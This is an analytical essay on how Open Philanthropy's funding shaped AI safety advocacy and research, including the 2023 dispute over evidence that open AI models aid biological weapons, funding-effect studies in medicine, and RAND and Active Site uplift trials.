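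At the time of its post, Open Philanthropy used its own survey, modelled roughly on the same outside one. The survey lets grantees complain in private, but it doesn't show the public whether they feel more pressure than other foundations' grantees do. Published answers from AI grantees, alongside those from other funders' grantees, would be better evidence than signed statements.

In a 2024 discussion of the subjects that Good Ventures had stopped funding, Moskovitz accepted a critic's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt and wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. He seems to have meant staff rather than grantees, but staff decide which grants to recommend. A critic in another discussion guessed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticised it, while Good Ventures would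 be less forgiving of people who criticised Moskovitz. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether he was right.

### The advocates it turned away

Open Philanthropy turned away many lobbyists, which a donor trying to build a lobby would have little reason to do. Muehlhauser wrote that it declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and that most of its AI money had not gone to advocacy for specific measures.

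The best-documented refusals are those sent to the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks from AI, because its director published the rejection letters. Open Philanthropy told him it thought highly of the group's policy ideas and had seen some progress in its lobbying. But it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, whose work is more politically sensitive and whose donors get worse tax treatment. It also doubted the group's political skills. Longview called the group's work good but said it had better uses for its donors' money. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund within the effective altruism movement, sent a form letter.

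The director, who had a grievance, estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and he thought it should have more advocates than researchers. He sent a draft of his complaint to the five largest institutional funders before publishing it, and he says that several corrected details without changing his main point. A senior director at the Brookings Institution, a large think tank, told him that Open Philanthropy had spent weeks negotiating with Brookings over a proposed AI safety communications project and then declined without a detailed explanation. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea of a donor buying as many voices as it can.

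But when the largest donor and several others all refuse to fund a group, it may disappear, and lawmakers never hear its argument. The donors' verdicts weren't fully independent. One person who advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on the Center for AI Policy wrote that he or she was no Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Leicht's July 2026 essay, *The Flood*, describes the result as a "handful" of advocacy organisations that follow a narrow line of tactical thinking. Leicht wants more money to go to a wider range of groups, so he is not hostile to AI safety funding in general.

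Donors who reject groups for poor lobbying select for skill, but those who reject groups for what they say affect which messages reach Congress. The Center for AI Policy seems to have faced both objections. Open Philanthropy's letter was mainly about skill. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund objected to the message, fearing that groups like this one confused AI that merely makes mistakes with AI that kills everyone, and would give up a clear warning to gain influence.

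Outsiders can rarely tell which filter a funder is applying. Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, but said it weighed them "holistically". Its letter to the Center for AI Policy gave no scores. Muehlhauser warned that people cannot infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. He may well be right, but then the refusals are also poor evidence of restraint, because a donor that filtered applicants by opinion would refuse most of them too.

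#### Right-of-centre groups

The dispute over right-of-centre groups is the clearest case in which a funder might have refused grants for political reasons. Critics had claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund any AI policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser wrote that he regularly recommended such work to several funders and thought it urgent because most people in the field were personally left of centre. A reader noted that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of those funders.

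Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said the boundary was fuzzy and far from what critics had claimed. He thought the shortage was of good proposals rather than money, because other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions.

Muehlhauser had said that the other donors turned down most of the grants he recommended to them, which shows that they decide independently. One critic replied that this also means a group Good Ventures won't support has a poor chance elsewhere, and that founders who know this will hesitate to work with Republicans. Muehlhauser answered that his team had consistently been able to help such work find funding. The two also disagreed about Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The critic put it at about 95%, which Muehlhauser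 said was wrong, especially for his own team.

Commenters in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* looked for counter-examples. They found three grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, for work on immigration, and support in 2021 for a justice centre at the American Conservative Union, which runs a well-known annual conservative conference. These grants show that the donor had no blanket objection to conservatives, but they were for other causes, and at least one came years before Good Ventures narrowed its giving. One critic gave a chatbot the list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and reported that it found no right-leaning American political group. He admitted that the check was rough, and he didn't trust the chatbot's answers to a follow-up question.

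In October 2025, Berger said that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. So the reluctance to fund such work was real, but it was narrower than the harshest critics said and has since eased. Before then, it probably made conservative arguments for AI safety scarcer in Washington.

### What other donors and the industry do

The remaining defence is that this kind of funding is not unusual. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations did much the same over Soviet warheads. Open Philanthropy has also funded advocacy unrelated to AI. It gave the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which wants alternatives to prison, $11.75 million in three grants between 2016 and 2018, according to Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups*. JustLeadershipUSA, which campaigns against mass imprisonment, got $4.44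 million. Open Philanthropy stopped making such grants in 2021, and a spokesperson said the grants had paid for projects to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together.

This answers the suspicion that the donor designed its methods for an AI campaign. It does less to show that the methods are harmless. Conservatives objected to those grants as well, and a common practice can still distort evidence, as researchers studying sponsorship in medicine have found. The donor's share of a field's funding also matters. Universities and governments fund a good deal of research on crime, whereas one donor supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

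Defenders also point to the AI industry. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna says "hundreds of billions of dollars" are going into making AI more capable. Philanthropic funding for safety is tiny by comparison.

The political version concerns Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors). Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported on 21 October that the group opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It raised more than $125 million in 2025 and had over $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

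The earlier figures suggest that industry was far outspending the safety side in politics, but the figures had changed by November. In the table, the donors come from Reuters, the fundraising figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

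| | Leading the Future | Public First and its affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, $50M together; the Brockmans, $25M | Anthropic, at least $40M |
| Raised by September 2026 | $125M | $80M |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54M | More than $63M |
| Spent on Alex Bores's House primary | $8M against him | $15M for him |
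| Candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores wrote New York's AI regulation law and lost his primary in June. His defeat energised the other side, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Leading the Future raised more money, but the group that wanted regulation spent more on the elections.

Those totals leave out much of these donors' political spending. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, mainly to help Republicans. Roughly half of that seems to have gone to groups other than Leading the Future. But Republicans differ over AI rules, so it would be wrong to count all of it as spending against regulation.

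The comparison also depends on a clear division between industry and safety, and Anthropic does not fit it. Anthropic, an AI company, supplied half of what Public First Action had raised, and some of its researchers gave directly to affiliated committees. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India put the couple's stake at about $500 million in late 2025. Tuna said they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, so that any large return would go to charity and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Unlike investors who fund Leading the Future, they gave up the chance of personal profit. But their charitable money would still grow if Anthropic did well, and Anthropic supports some of the rules that their grantees want.

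Candidates didn't always agree with the groups that spent money to support them, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee in her primary, though she was one of the House members who had signed the 2023 letter calling AI safety research self-referential. Her criticism of the research evidently didn't turn supporters of regulation against her.

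Still, the rival's budget has no bearing on whether the donor's evidence is sound. Suppose an experiment gives a chatbot to 20 volunteers and no chatbot to another 20, then sets them all a dangerous task. Twelve of the first group succeed and eight of the second, so the chatbot seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. With so few people, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 30 points,

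so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 10-point fall to a 50-point rise. That range would be the same if Leading the Future spent nothing or spent $500 million.

An opponent's money can help lawmakers judge evidence only if some of it pays for checking that evidence. Leading the Future bought television ads, text messages and leaflets. If it had instead funded a repeat of that experiment with 400 volunteers, the margin of error would have fallen to about 10 points, whichever side the result favoured.

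## Following one set of citations: open AI models and biological weapons, 2023

In November 2023, an unpaid writer using the name 1a3orn traced one AI policy paper's citations about biological weapons back to their sources. He published the results in *Propaganda or Science*, a post on LessWrong, the main forum of the online rationalist community. He concluded that none of the citations gave good evidence for the paper's advice, and that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the weak ones.

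The dispute was about open AI models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so anyone can download, run and change the models. Meta released its models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights private. Biden's executive order had just asked for a government report on the risks and benefits of open models, so evidence that they could help terrorists was immediately relevant.

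### The policy paper and its sources

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Elizabeth Seger and several of her 21 co-authors worked at GovAI. Two others worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had also started with Open Philanthropy's money.

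Their main worry was that a developer can't take an open model back. Anyone with the weights can strip out the safety filters or train the model further on harmful material, and nobody can make users install a fix. A company that keeps its weights and offers the model over the internet can still watch for misuse. They therefore wanted developers to assess the risks before releasing a model and to consider releasing it in stages. They wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability law, licences or fines when the stakes were high.

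They listed biological weapons as a danger, alongside cyberattacks and mass disinformation, and cited other people's work for evidence on biology, as policy writers usually do.

1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the company's models. Anthropic then reported in a blog post that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with internet access alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but feared serious risks within two or three years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress much the same. Seger and her co-authors cited both the blog post and a newspaper article about his testimony, so the two citations relied on one company's judgement. Anthropic published no data, so outsiders could not tell how large the effect was, or whether the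 experts had spent as long searching the internet as they had questioning the model.

1a3orn also thought the authors had overstated what some OpenAI material showed. They cited its GPT-4 report as evidence that a model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but the passage he found concerned compounds that were already public. A commenter replied that the report did support the policy paper's sentence, and that a model's skill with known compounds is some evidence of what a better model might do.

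Another source was an overview of how AI might contribute to biological misuse. Its author ran no experiment. He suggested that chatbots might help by, for example, teaching or advising on laboratory work, and speculated that they could have helped some weapons programmes that failed in the past. He left open whether chatbots taught such things better than search engines did, called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for careful experiments. Seger and her co-authors cited him for the claim that highly capable models "could" make it easier for non-experts to get known biological weapons. "Could" was accurate, but readers would probably have expected the cited source to contain evidence.

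That left one experiment, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, by a team that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Two members of the team worked for SecureBio. The team asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots answered many of their questions. No group tried the same task with only a search engine.

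Others cited this exercise widely. The Center for AI Safety used it to support a claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. The overview also cited it, as did a chair's statement for Helena Biosecurity, a group that had held a meeting on AI and biology. Seger and her co-authors cited the exercise, the overview and the statement, but only the exercise contained an experiment.

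### Two tests for the evidence

1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim that open models make biological attacks more likely:

1. **Substitution:** can a model provide information that people couldn't easily get elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook?
2. **The blocker:** is a lack of information what stops people from making these weapons, or is it something else, such as materials or practical skill?

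The student exercise doesn't provide enough information to answer the first question. Suppose 75% of students find some item with a chatbot. The chatbot added nothing if 75% would also have found it with a search engine, and 50 percentage points if only 25% would have. The exercise would have produced the same result in both cases.

1a3orn ran a few searches himself and easily found most of the alarming material. This is weak evidence too, because he had already read the paper and knew what to look for. A student starting from nothing might have done much worse.

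Stanford HAI, a university institute, made a similar point the following month in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). It asked policymakers to focus more on the "marginal risks" of open models, meaning the danger they add to what already exists.

For the second test, 1a3orn compared biological weapons with atomic bombs. Learning how a bomb works is probably not the main obstacle to building one, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If some other obstacle made up 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, he wrote, a chatbot could remove only the remaining 0.1%.

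His percentages are less reassuring if an attacker has to clear several hurdles in a row. Suppose 80% of would-be attackers can find the information unaided, and one in 1,000 of those can do everything else. The share who succeed is

0.8 × 0.001 = 0.08%.

If a chatbot gives all of them the information, the share becomes

1 × 0.001 = 0.1%.

The chance of success has risen by a quarter, but that is only two more successes for every 10,000 people who try. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each success does. 1a3orn had written that if open AI sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh a hundred attacks like the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. Commenters objected that biosecurity specialists mainly fear pandemics, which could kill far more. He answered that at least one of the papers he had examined used anthrax as an example.

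GovAI later returned to this problem in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which offers a method for turning capability test results into estimates of attack risk, using past cases, expert judgement and forecasts from comparable events. Its author acknowledges "much expert debate" about how seriously to take the threat, especially from people acting alone.

### Present and future models

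While 1a3orn was writing, Esvelt's team released a second paper, on whether publishing the weights of future models would help many more people get hold of dangerous pathogens. This time the participants had between college-level and graduate-level knowledge of biology. They tried to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus by questioning two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one as released and one that the researchers had altered to stop it refusing requests. They could also search the web for papers the chatbots mentioned. The researchers scored the chat logs against a checklist built from public sources.

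The participants found several but not all of the items. Again, nobody worked with a search engine alone. The researchers made the checklist from public sources, which showed that experts could find the information without a chatbot, but not how many non-experts could.

A co-author who posts as "a g" conceded that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it "for various reasons". The co-author also acknowledged that the paper did not show that the open models available at the time made an attack significantly more likely, and that it "doesn't really answer" whether they were worse than an internet search.

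The team had also trained the altered model on virology papers. Critics said that if this helped, the danger came from the papers, which anyone could read. On 1 November, the team revised its paper to say the extra training had made no real difference. 1a3orn objected that the team reported no experiment comparing the model with and without that training. The co-author said the team had been able to assess this, but the assessment should have been in the paper.

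The co-author stood by the team's larger claim that more capable open models would make pathogens easier to obtain, because a chatbot can act as a cheap expert tutor. The co-author asked whether doubters would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years. The co-author also argued that anyone who expected the models to help find cures should expect them to help with weapons too, because much of the knowledge is the same.

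This is a good argument, but the researchers could have made it without the experiment. The co-author more or less admitted this when explaining that a test with non-experts would be clearer to policymakers. 1a3orn also thought the argument applied too broadly. He replaced the language models in a passage from the paper with Google search, and it still read sensibly as a warning, although few people would ban search engines because of it. A commenter who favoured open models offered a better standard. Electric light and paper also help weapon makers, so the question should be whether AI helps them more than it helps everyone else.

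Seger and her co-authors could have replied similarly. A commenter quoted their footnote on page 31, where they wrote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky and were making no predictions about the next generation. They had also written that current models "arguably" had not crossed the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. The commenter was right that the paper did not recommend banning existing open models.

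1a3orn accepted that he should have paid more attention to the difference between present and future models. But he pointed to page 8, where Seger and colleagues wrote that "it is prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. That is not quite a prediction, but a lawmaker could easily read it as one. Seger and colleagues also wanted governments to start working immediately on ways to enforce safety measures. Their case for acting early relied on what future models might do, and the biology citations were little help in judging when models would become that capable.

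A co-author of the policy paper said that 1a3orn had validly criticized the quality of its biology sources and how strongly it presented its case. The co-author also corrected his claim that many people in AI policy had praised the paper, which was his reason for choosing it. The four people he linked to were all co-authors and, according to this one, had only complimented Seger or said they were pleased to have contributed.

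He was also wrong to imply that Esvelt's team wanted to criminalise open models. In the second paper, they proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. 1a3orn replied that this would amount to a ban, because 99.9% of open-source software would never have appeared if the government had demanded such insurance in 1995. His comparison assumes that insurers would have charged a lot for ordinary software. A commenter pointed out that insurance should be cheap where the risk is demonstrably low, but this could be hard to demonstrate for a new kind of model, so both may have had a point.

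Later work supported 1a3orn's doubts about the models of the time. In a controlled comparison, RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a chatbot, according to the newsletter essay *AI Biorisk*. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research and found no immediate risk from the models then available, though some of them worked at Cohere, a company that sells language models. Models have improved greatly since then, so these findings don't show how dangerous a new open model would be in 2026.

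### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Some people who replied to 1a3orn said that biosecurity researchers know more than they can publish, because some facts are "information hazards," meaning that spreading them could help someone do harm. A SecureBio employee, who disclosed having Open Philanthropy funding, wrote that people in the field had formed their views partly from examples they could not share. The employee also acknowledged that if someone misinterprets a secret example, outsiders can't correct the mistake because they never see the example.

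1a3orn answered that organisations asking for laws on the basis of secret evidence should be beyond reproach in their reasoning, evidence and funding. He suggested that they pay people who disagree with them to work on joint studies. The employee liked the suggestion but doubted that secret evidence was unusual in a democracy, since intelligence agencies often supply the reasons for laws on spying and nuclear secrets. Another commenter brought up the claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which the American government based partly on secret intelligence.

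Governments can show secret evidence to people with no stake in the answer, such as legislators on intelligence committees. Nobody in the discussion said that such people had examined the evidence on chatbots. Without that check, a lawmaker who trusts secret evidence has to trust the person who reports it, so that person's funding and beliefs matter more.

The need for secrecy also doesn't justify everything that was left out. Researchers can hide the answers on a checklist and still publish average scores for people who had a chatbot and people who had only a search engine, which would not help a terrorist. Esvelt's team had already left most of the details out of its second paper, and the co-author thought this might let them run a search-only group after publication, since new participants couldn't look up the answers. Anthropic could have published the same kind of comparison without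 revealing what its models had said.

### The grants and two explanations

At the end of his post, 1a3orn listed what Open Philanthropy had given to the people and organisations behind the citations.

| Person or body | Part in the citations | Open Philanthropy money, by 1a3orn's count |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the student exercise | About $1.4M |
| Helena | Apparently ran Helena Biosecurity, which put out the chair's statement | $0.5M |
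| The overview's author | Wrote the overview | $77,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the student exercise | At least $4M |
| GovAI | Published the policy paper | At least $5M |

These figures are his own. Open Philanthropy's grant pages confirm that it funded SecureBio and GovAI, but SecureBio's general support grant came a year after his post.

The five figures add up to about $11 million, although he put the total at "at least tens of millions". Two of the figures are minimums, and his diagram may have covered other grantees. But most of the $11 million went to GovAI and the Center for AI Safety, which cited the evidence and did not produce it. The three recipients linked to the exercise, the overview and the statement had received about $2 million, which also paid for other work.

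The list leaves out Anthropic, which supplied what 1a3orn considered the best evidence. Anthropic wasn't a grantee, but Moskovitz had invested in it in 2021. It sold access to a model whose weights it kept private, and rules against open models could have hurt some of its competitors. A reader worried about conflicts of interest would have had more reason to ask about Anthropic's business than about a $77,000 grant.

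1a3orn offered two explanations. In the first, Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and paid for experiments, but these lacked a control group through "an unfortunate oversight", and policy writers then overstated the results. In the second, Open Philanthropy already favoured a ban and got the research it wanted to support one, "good enough to include in a policy paper as a footnote". He added that the truth might lie between the two, and he later made his ending more tentative after criticism.

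His evidence can't show which explanation is right. A careless donor and a cynical one would both have funded experiments without controls, and policy writers could have overstated the results in either case. He would have needed to know what Open Philanthropy asked for, whether it had turned down a better design, or what it did when it learned of the flaw. He also didn't look at studies of the same question with other sponsors, so he couldn't tell whether researchers without the donor's money did better work.

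The replies provide a little of the missing information. The second team deliberately left out a search-only group. The co-author didn't say why, but the researchers may have lacked time or money. Someone who had spent a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy wrote that, as far as they knew, the donor had never asked for work on a particular subject, apart from one project on safety standards. They guessed that it had not asked for these papers either.

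1a3orn went too far in also claiming that nothing in the chain, except perhaps Anthropic's unpublished tests, could have found that open models were safe. The students might have got nothing useful out of the chatbots, which would have been reassuring about those models. But the exercise could not have found that chatbots help people but no more than a search engine does, the result that mattered most to the policy debate.

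One commenter, who agreed with most of the post, offered a third explanation that doesn't depend on donors. Most AI safety researchers aren't biologists, the commenter argued, so many accepted headline results about biology without reading the studies, and information hazards made checking harder. The commenter admitted to doing some of this.

### A grantee who doubted the risk

Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research that reached the opposite conclusion. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argued that only well-resourced groups intent on harm could use biotechnology to create an agent capable of causing a global catastrophe, and that poorly funded terrorists, hobbyists and careless scientists could not. He therefore thought governments should spend less effort on restricting access to biotechnology and more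 on intelligence work to find large weapons programmes.

Michael Montague worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his acknowledgements, he credits Open Philanthropy grants with supporting the work and thanks Esvelt for "numerous stimulating and cordial disagreements". So the donor was funding people on both sides of the argument, and they were talking to each other. Montague described his case as theoretical, and it concerned the worst disasters rather than smaller attacks, so it can't settle the question any more than the student exercise can.

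1a3orn had probably read this paper. To support his second test, he mentioned an unnamed paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that developing a weapon is much harder than learning how one works. He complained that he couldn't find any mention of it on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the institute's own website. If that paper was Montague's, 1a3orn listed the donor's grants to the people he criticised but left out its support for the one he agreed with. Including that grant would make the list look much less like a donor buying a conclusion.

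Paying doubters would still do little to inform lawmakers if policy writers didn't cite them. Montague's paper is not among the biology citations that 1a3orn followed, so readers of the policy paper saw the funded speculation that chatbots might help attackers but not the funded argument that information was a minor obstacle. The omission may be innocent, since both papers date from 2023 and Seger and colleagues may have finished theirs before they could have read Montague's.

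## Does a shared funder change what studies find?

In medicine, researchers have counted how often sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor, a tendency they call the funding effect. No one appears to have done this count for AI safety research, so critics and defenders have to argue from other fields and from a few experiments on chatbots and biology.

A sponsor can produce a funding effect by altering results, for instance if it handles the data or rewrites a paper's conclusions. It can also do so by choosing which questions and people to fund, or by publishing only the results it likes. Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. On average, one trial will look successful, and if the company publishes only that one, doctors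 will see only evidence that the drug works.

### Measuring the effect in medicine

The best-known estimate comes from a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that compiles reviews of medical research. It combined 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials, typically by sorting the trials of one class of drugs by who had paid for them, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials with company sponsors were about 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The reviewers couldn't explain the gap by the usual signs of a badly designed trial. An earlier edition, which covered 48 studies, also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market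 Drugs*.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those that had other funders too. Some of that gap may arise because public funders prefer harder questions, which would lower the success rate of the trials they join. Even 80% is high, partly because companies usually run large trials only on drugs that did well in small ones.

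The effect looks larger in research on drinks. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable paper were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for it. Among 35 experimental studies, the industry alone had funded 16, and none of those was unfavourable. Seven of the other 19 were. If those seven had fallen at random among the 35, the chance that all of them would miss the industry's 16 is

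(19 × 18 × … × 13) / (35 × 34 × … × 29) ≈ 0.7%.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the count can't show which route the money took.

Drug companies have the opportunity to alter trial results. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that The Lancet published in 2008 and 2009. Only one trial had academic authors enter the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

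The tobacco industry relied more on choosing which questions to study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how cigarette makers set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, with distinguished scientists on its advisory board. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research and produced nearly 2,600 papers. But the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, and some went to studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of this research was good, and the council could mislead the public without changing any results. Its motives came out only through litigation in the 1990s.

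### Donors who want a law rather than a sale

Unlike drug and tobacco companies, Coefficient Giving has no product to sell, though its main funders' charitable money includes the stake in Anthropic. The studies of drug and drink research reveal little about a donor like this because they compared company funding with other funding. They would have counted a trial paid for by a campaigning charity as one without industry funding. If trials funded by such charities lean the opposite way from industry's, they account for some of the measured gap.

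Tobacco control is a closer parallel. Michael Bloomberg's foundation funds research on smoking and campaigns to restrict it, so it is a shared funder in much the same sense as Coefficient Giving. Researchers could, for example, compare e-cigarette studies funded by such donors, by the tobacco industry and by neither. Nobody seems to have published that comparison with an estimate of how much the charitable money affects findings.

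Without direct evidence, one can only ask which causes of the funding effect depend on the funder having a product to sell. Control of the data mostly does, because companies run trials to get a drug approved or sold, while a donor that gives general support has no obvious reason to control anyone's data. The donor also has less to lose if it is wrong. If fears about AI and biology proved unfounded, Coefficient Giving could spend more on malaria, whereas a drug company can't easily replace a failed drug. Staff who have spent their careers on AI risk might find the change harder than the institution would.

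Funding can influence researchers even when the funder has no product to sell, because a scientist who wants another grant has the same reason to please a charity as a company. The scientist may not notice this influence. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) cites evidence that conflicts of interest often work unconsciously, and that small gifts sway doctors who believe the gifts don't affect them.

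Philanthropic funders choose which work to support just as other funders do, and their choices may matter more here because one donor supplies so much of the field's philanthropic money. Sincere belief can also cause bias, even when everyone involved is honest. A donor convinced that AI is dangerous may readily accept an alarming result but treat a reassuring one as a flawed study that someone should repeat.

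Measuring the effect in AI research would be difficult. Most reports of medical trials state who funded them, so reviewers can sort them by funder. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three major machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of them. Yet 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers included thanks to a company in their acknowledgements.

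### Experiments that could have found no danger

A more direct test is whether the donor and its associates paid for experiments that could have contradicted their fears, and whether the researchers published the results that did. The criticised 2023 experiments lacked a comparison group that used only internet search, which such a test needs.

RAND ran an experiment with such a group that same year. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised researchers into 12 teams of three, which played attackers planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots, with access assigned at random. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans from 1 (completely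 unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Based on the published figures, the margin of error is about one point, so the chatbots' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. Even a gain of 0.8 would have raised the average score only to 4.3, and a 4 on RAND's scale means a plan with multiple flaws.

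The design still had weaknesses. One of the chatbots refused many detailed questions, so part of the null result may reflect its safety training rather than its knowledge. The teams' skills also seemed to matter more than whether they had a chatbot. An extra team of experienced chatbot users wrote the highest-scoring plan, though fewer experts marked it. Judging by the team's chat logs, the biology came mostly from reading scientific papers.

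RAND had announced the study's design in 2023, so dropping the results quietly would have been awkward. It then described the study to its policy newsletter readers in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that a US government commission on biotechnology reached a similar conclusion about chatbots the same month.

It is less clear who paid for the study. Mouton and colleagues name no donor and credit "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". Part of Open Philanthropy's April 2023 gift had gone into RAND's new research fund, and the team began testing chatbots that summer. The centre that Jeff Alstott directed oversaw the work. Open Philanthropy therefore probably paid for some of the study, but no public document confirms this.

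Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND after the null result. It gave again in July 2024 and later made the $6 million gift to Alstott's centre. It gave a further $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. An undated Open Philanthropy page records another $14 million for biosecurity work. Matheny could spend all three sums as he saw fit. A donor paying for alarming results would have had good reason to attach conditions or fund someone else. One case can't show how Open Philanthropy would treat a small research group that depended on its money and reported a null result.

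RAND is also unusually able to resist a donor. Gifts and foundation grants supplied about a fifth of its $469.7 million in revenue in the 2025 financial year, and most of the rest came from government, according to RAND's *How We're Funded* page. The page lists Coefficient Giving and Longview among the donors of unrestricted gifts and Jaan Tallinn among those who direct their gifts. RAND's AI teams may depend on these donors much more than RAND as a whole does.

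#### The laboratory trial

Planning a biological attack is easier than carrying out the laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested the laboratory part in the summer of 2025, in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials instead of a pathogen. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

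The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the chatbot group (about 31) would do so. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the chatbot group (5.2%) succeeded.

The researchers expected chatbots to help a great deal, but the main result they published showed no help. They had also made the result difficult to adjust by registering the trial publicly before it began and fixing the analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had chatbots.

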